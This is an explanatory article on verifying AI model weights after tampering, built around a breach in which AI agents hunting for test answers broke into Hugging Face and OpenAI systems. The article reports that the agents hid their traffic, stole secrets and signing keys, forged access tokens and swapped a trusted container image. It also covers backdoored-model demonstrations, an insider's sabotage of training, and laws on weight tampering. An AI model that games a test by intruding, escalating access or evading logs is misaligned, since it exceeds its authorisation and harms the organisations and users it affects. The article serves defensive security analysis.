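If Hugging Face relied only on its activity logs to clear the models, its evidence is weaker than a digest comparison, which works even if nobody knows what the intruder did. Someone with administrator rights can sometimes delete log entries, and even complete logs can be hard to read. The agents had encoded their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had taken. Hugging Face found the rest after reproducing the agents' encoding.

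The accounts also seem to disagree about the source code. According to noze, Hugging Face found no unauthorised commits or *branches* (separate lines of changes in a repository). OpenAI says that an agent modified a repository and that somebody later deleted the branch. Both could be true if Hugging Face was describing what remained afterwards. To avoid such confusion, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recommends separate statements about what the agents accessed, what they modified and what reached the public.

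Most of this evidence comes from the two companies involved, OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI said in late July that the security company CrowdStrike was helping to check its understanding of what the agents did on both companies' networks. noze still listed independent forensic confirmation of Hugging Face's account as missing.

The agents were looking for test answers and had no obvious reason to alter a model. The absence of known changes therefore doesn't show that Hugging Face would have stopped a saboteur with the same access.

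### What independent records would have added

Hugging Face displays a SHA-256 digest for each large weight file, but an intruder who controls the site may be able to change the digest along with the file. An intruder who replaces the file using a user's stolen credentials doesn't need to change the digest, because the site treats the replacement as a normal update and displays the new file's digest.

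An authority outside Hugging Face could have stored the digests from before the breach. The digests for the more than 1.8 million GGUF files that Fogel and Cohen's team counted in April would take up only about 58 MB.

Recomputing the hashes would be a bigger job but still feasible. If the files average 5 GB, they total about 9 petabytes. A hundred processor cores, each hashing 2 GB per second, would need 12.5 hours if the storage could supply data that fast.

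Some files would not match the digests the authority had stored because their owners had since updated them. If the owners had signed their updates, the authority could have set those files aside and asked about the rest. Hugging Face could then have published how many files matched, how many had signed updates and how many remained unexplained.

The records would help only if the intruders couldn't reach the authority's signing key. In July, the agents stole a key that Hugging Face used to sign access tokens, which let programs into its systems, and made valid tokens of their own. If the company had kept a key for signing models in the same place, the agents could have put valid signatures on altered models.

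At OpenAI, agents also stole the signing key of an internal server that supplied software packages. On 19 July, agents running a different model found the key among files left on the server and used it to regain administrator access. Even after the original intruder has gone, a stolen key therefore remains dangerous until everyone stops accepting it.

### A substituted file at OpenAI

The agents did replace one trusted file, though it was a container image and not a model. OpenAI's package server kept local copies of images from outside sources. According to OpenAI, an agent exploited a flaw in the server as follows:

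1. Agents uploaded their own image to an outside account.
2. An agent sent the server a specially written request, which the server interpreted in two different ways.
3. The server fetched the agents' image but stored it under the name of a trusted one.

Any machine that later requested the trusted image by name could have received and run the agents' version instead. The agent was trying to make this happen on the machine it had been assigned to break into for the test. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any machine had downloaded the false image.

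If a machine had requested the image by digest, its software would have detected the wrong contents and rejected them. Models are exposed to the same risk when a company's software requests, for example, the latest version of Gemma from an internal server. Specifying the digest removes the risk, but someone then has to update the digest whenever the company wants a newer version.

### Demonstrations and attacks

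Confirmed cases in which an attacker altered a released model's weights and got the copy to users are hard to find, but researchers have shown that such an attack is possible. In 2023, the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, a language model from the research group EleutherAI, using the same method as Stealthium's later demonstration. The altered model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but otherwise behaved almost normally. Mithril uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

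Comparing the copy's digest with the original's would have revealed the change. But a user who didn't notice the missing letter might have compared it with a digest from the same false page, which would have matched.

Real attacks also use false names, but the attackers often hide malicious code in the repository and leave the weights alone. In May 2026, Hugging Face took down a misleadingly named repository that exposed Windows users to data-stealing malware. Attackers may prefer this method because malicious code can steal passwords immediately, whereas an altered model is useful to them only if somebody relies on its answers.

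Misleading names work because people choose models by publisher. Jiang and colleagues interviewed 12 developers who used Hugging Face models and found that they commonly chose those from leading companies such as Google and Meta. An attestation authority could therefore expose an imitation only if the user said which model they thought they had.

Insiders have caused at least two documented incidents. In October 2024, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, confirmed it had dismissed an intern for sabotaging the training of a research model, and said its commercial models were unaffected. A digest computed at the end of training would not have revealed this kind of sabotage.

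In May 2025, somebody at xAI made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of Grok, the company's chatbot on X. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and users noticed almost immediately. The tampering changed Grok's instructions but not its weights.

xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts and adding checks on employees' changes. Anyone can compute the digest of a published prompt, but they also need evidence that the running chatbot uses it. A signed report from a trusted execution environment could provide that evidence.

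### What the lack of known cases shows

Undetected tampering leaves no record, so the number of known cases depends on how much tampering there is and on how often people discover it. If somebody discovers and reports each case with probability *p*, and the discoveries are independent, the chance that *n* cases all stay unknown is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If attackers have altered ten models and each alteration has a 50% chance of discovery, the chance that none has been discovered is about 0.1%. If each alteration has only a 5% chance of discovery, the chance that none has been discovered is about 60%.

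The same formula shows how many cases could exist while still leaving at least a 5% chance that none is known:

| Chance of discovering each case | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

The 50% row may be realistic for damage that makes a model produce nonsense, because users would complain. For a backdoor with a secret trigger, even 1% may be too high if nobody compares the weights with the original. The lack of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence that attackers have not often wrecked popular models, but we can infer little from it about how many they have altered subtly.

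If more people verified their models, the number of reported cases might rise at first even if attackers did nothing new. Many of the mismatches would come from failed downloads or routine updates, so anyone compiling statistics would need to know the cause of each one.

Public reports are also incomplete because a company that finds an altered model on its own servers can replace it without telling anyone, unless the law requires a report.

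### Legal duties

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act is one of the few US state laws that deal directly with unauthorised changes to weights. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, though many of its duties begin in 2028 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). The Act closely follows earlier laws in California and New York but adds a compulsory independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

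The engrossed bill, an earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, deals with altered weights in two places:

- **Protection:** From 2028, large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, whether by insiders or outsiders.
- **Reporting:** A developer must report an unauthorised modification of weights to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it happened, but only if it led to death or bodily injury.

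Neither provision specifies a method such as digests, signatures or attestation, and neither do the bill's rules on audits and on the reports developers must publish with new models.

The duty to protect weights applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. It covers only unreleased weights, so it would not apply to a tampered copy of a model that anyone can download. It also doesn't mention tokenizers or chat templates, although changing them can do as much harm. A hub that trains no models of this size has no duties under these provisions, even if it distributes such models to millions of people.

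The reporting rule excludes most of the cases that digests are good at detecting. A developer that finds a backdoor in its weights before anyone gets hurt doesn't have to report it under the provision on modified weights. The state would therefore learn little from these reports about how often tampering happens.

The bill's audit requirement could indirectly make integrity checks compulsory. The bill requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they do. If a developer promises in its framework to compare the digests of its weights with signed records, the auditor can ask for evidence. The bill also forbids materially false statements about following the framework, so the promise would have legal force. But a developer could instead promise only access controls and staff training.

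The bill also requires developers to publish reports on new models that give the release date, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, among other things. Large developers must add machine-readable summaries of their risk assessments, to make claims about the model easier to verify. If the reports included the root digest, an auditor could confirm exactly which version was assessed, but the bill doesn't require this.

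The European Union's AI Act also doesn't specify a method. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it doesn't mention digests or signatures. This duty isn't limited to unreleased weights.
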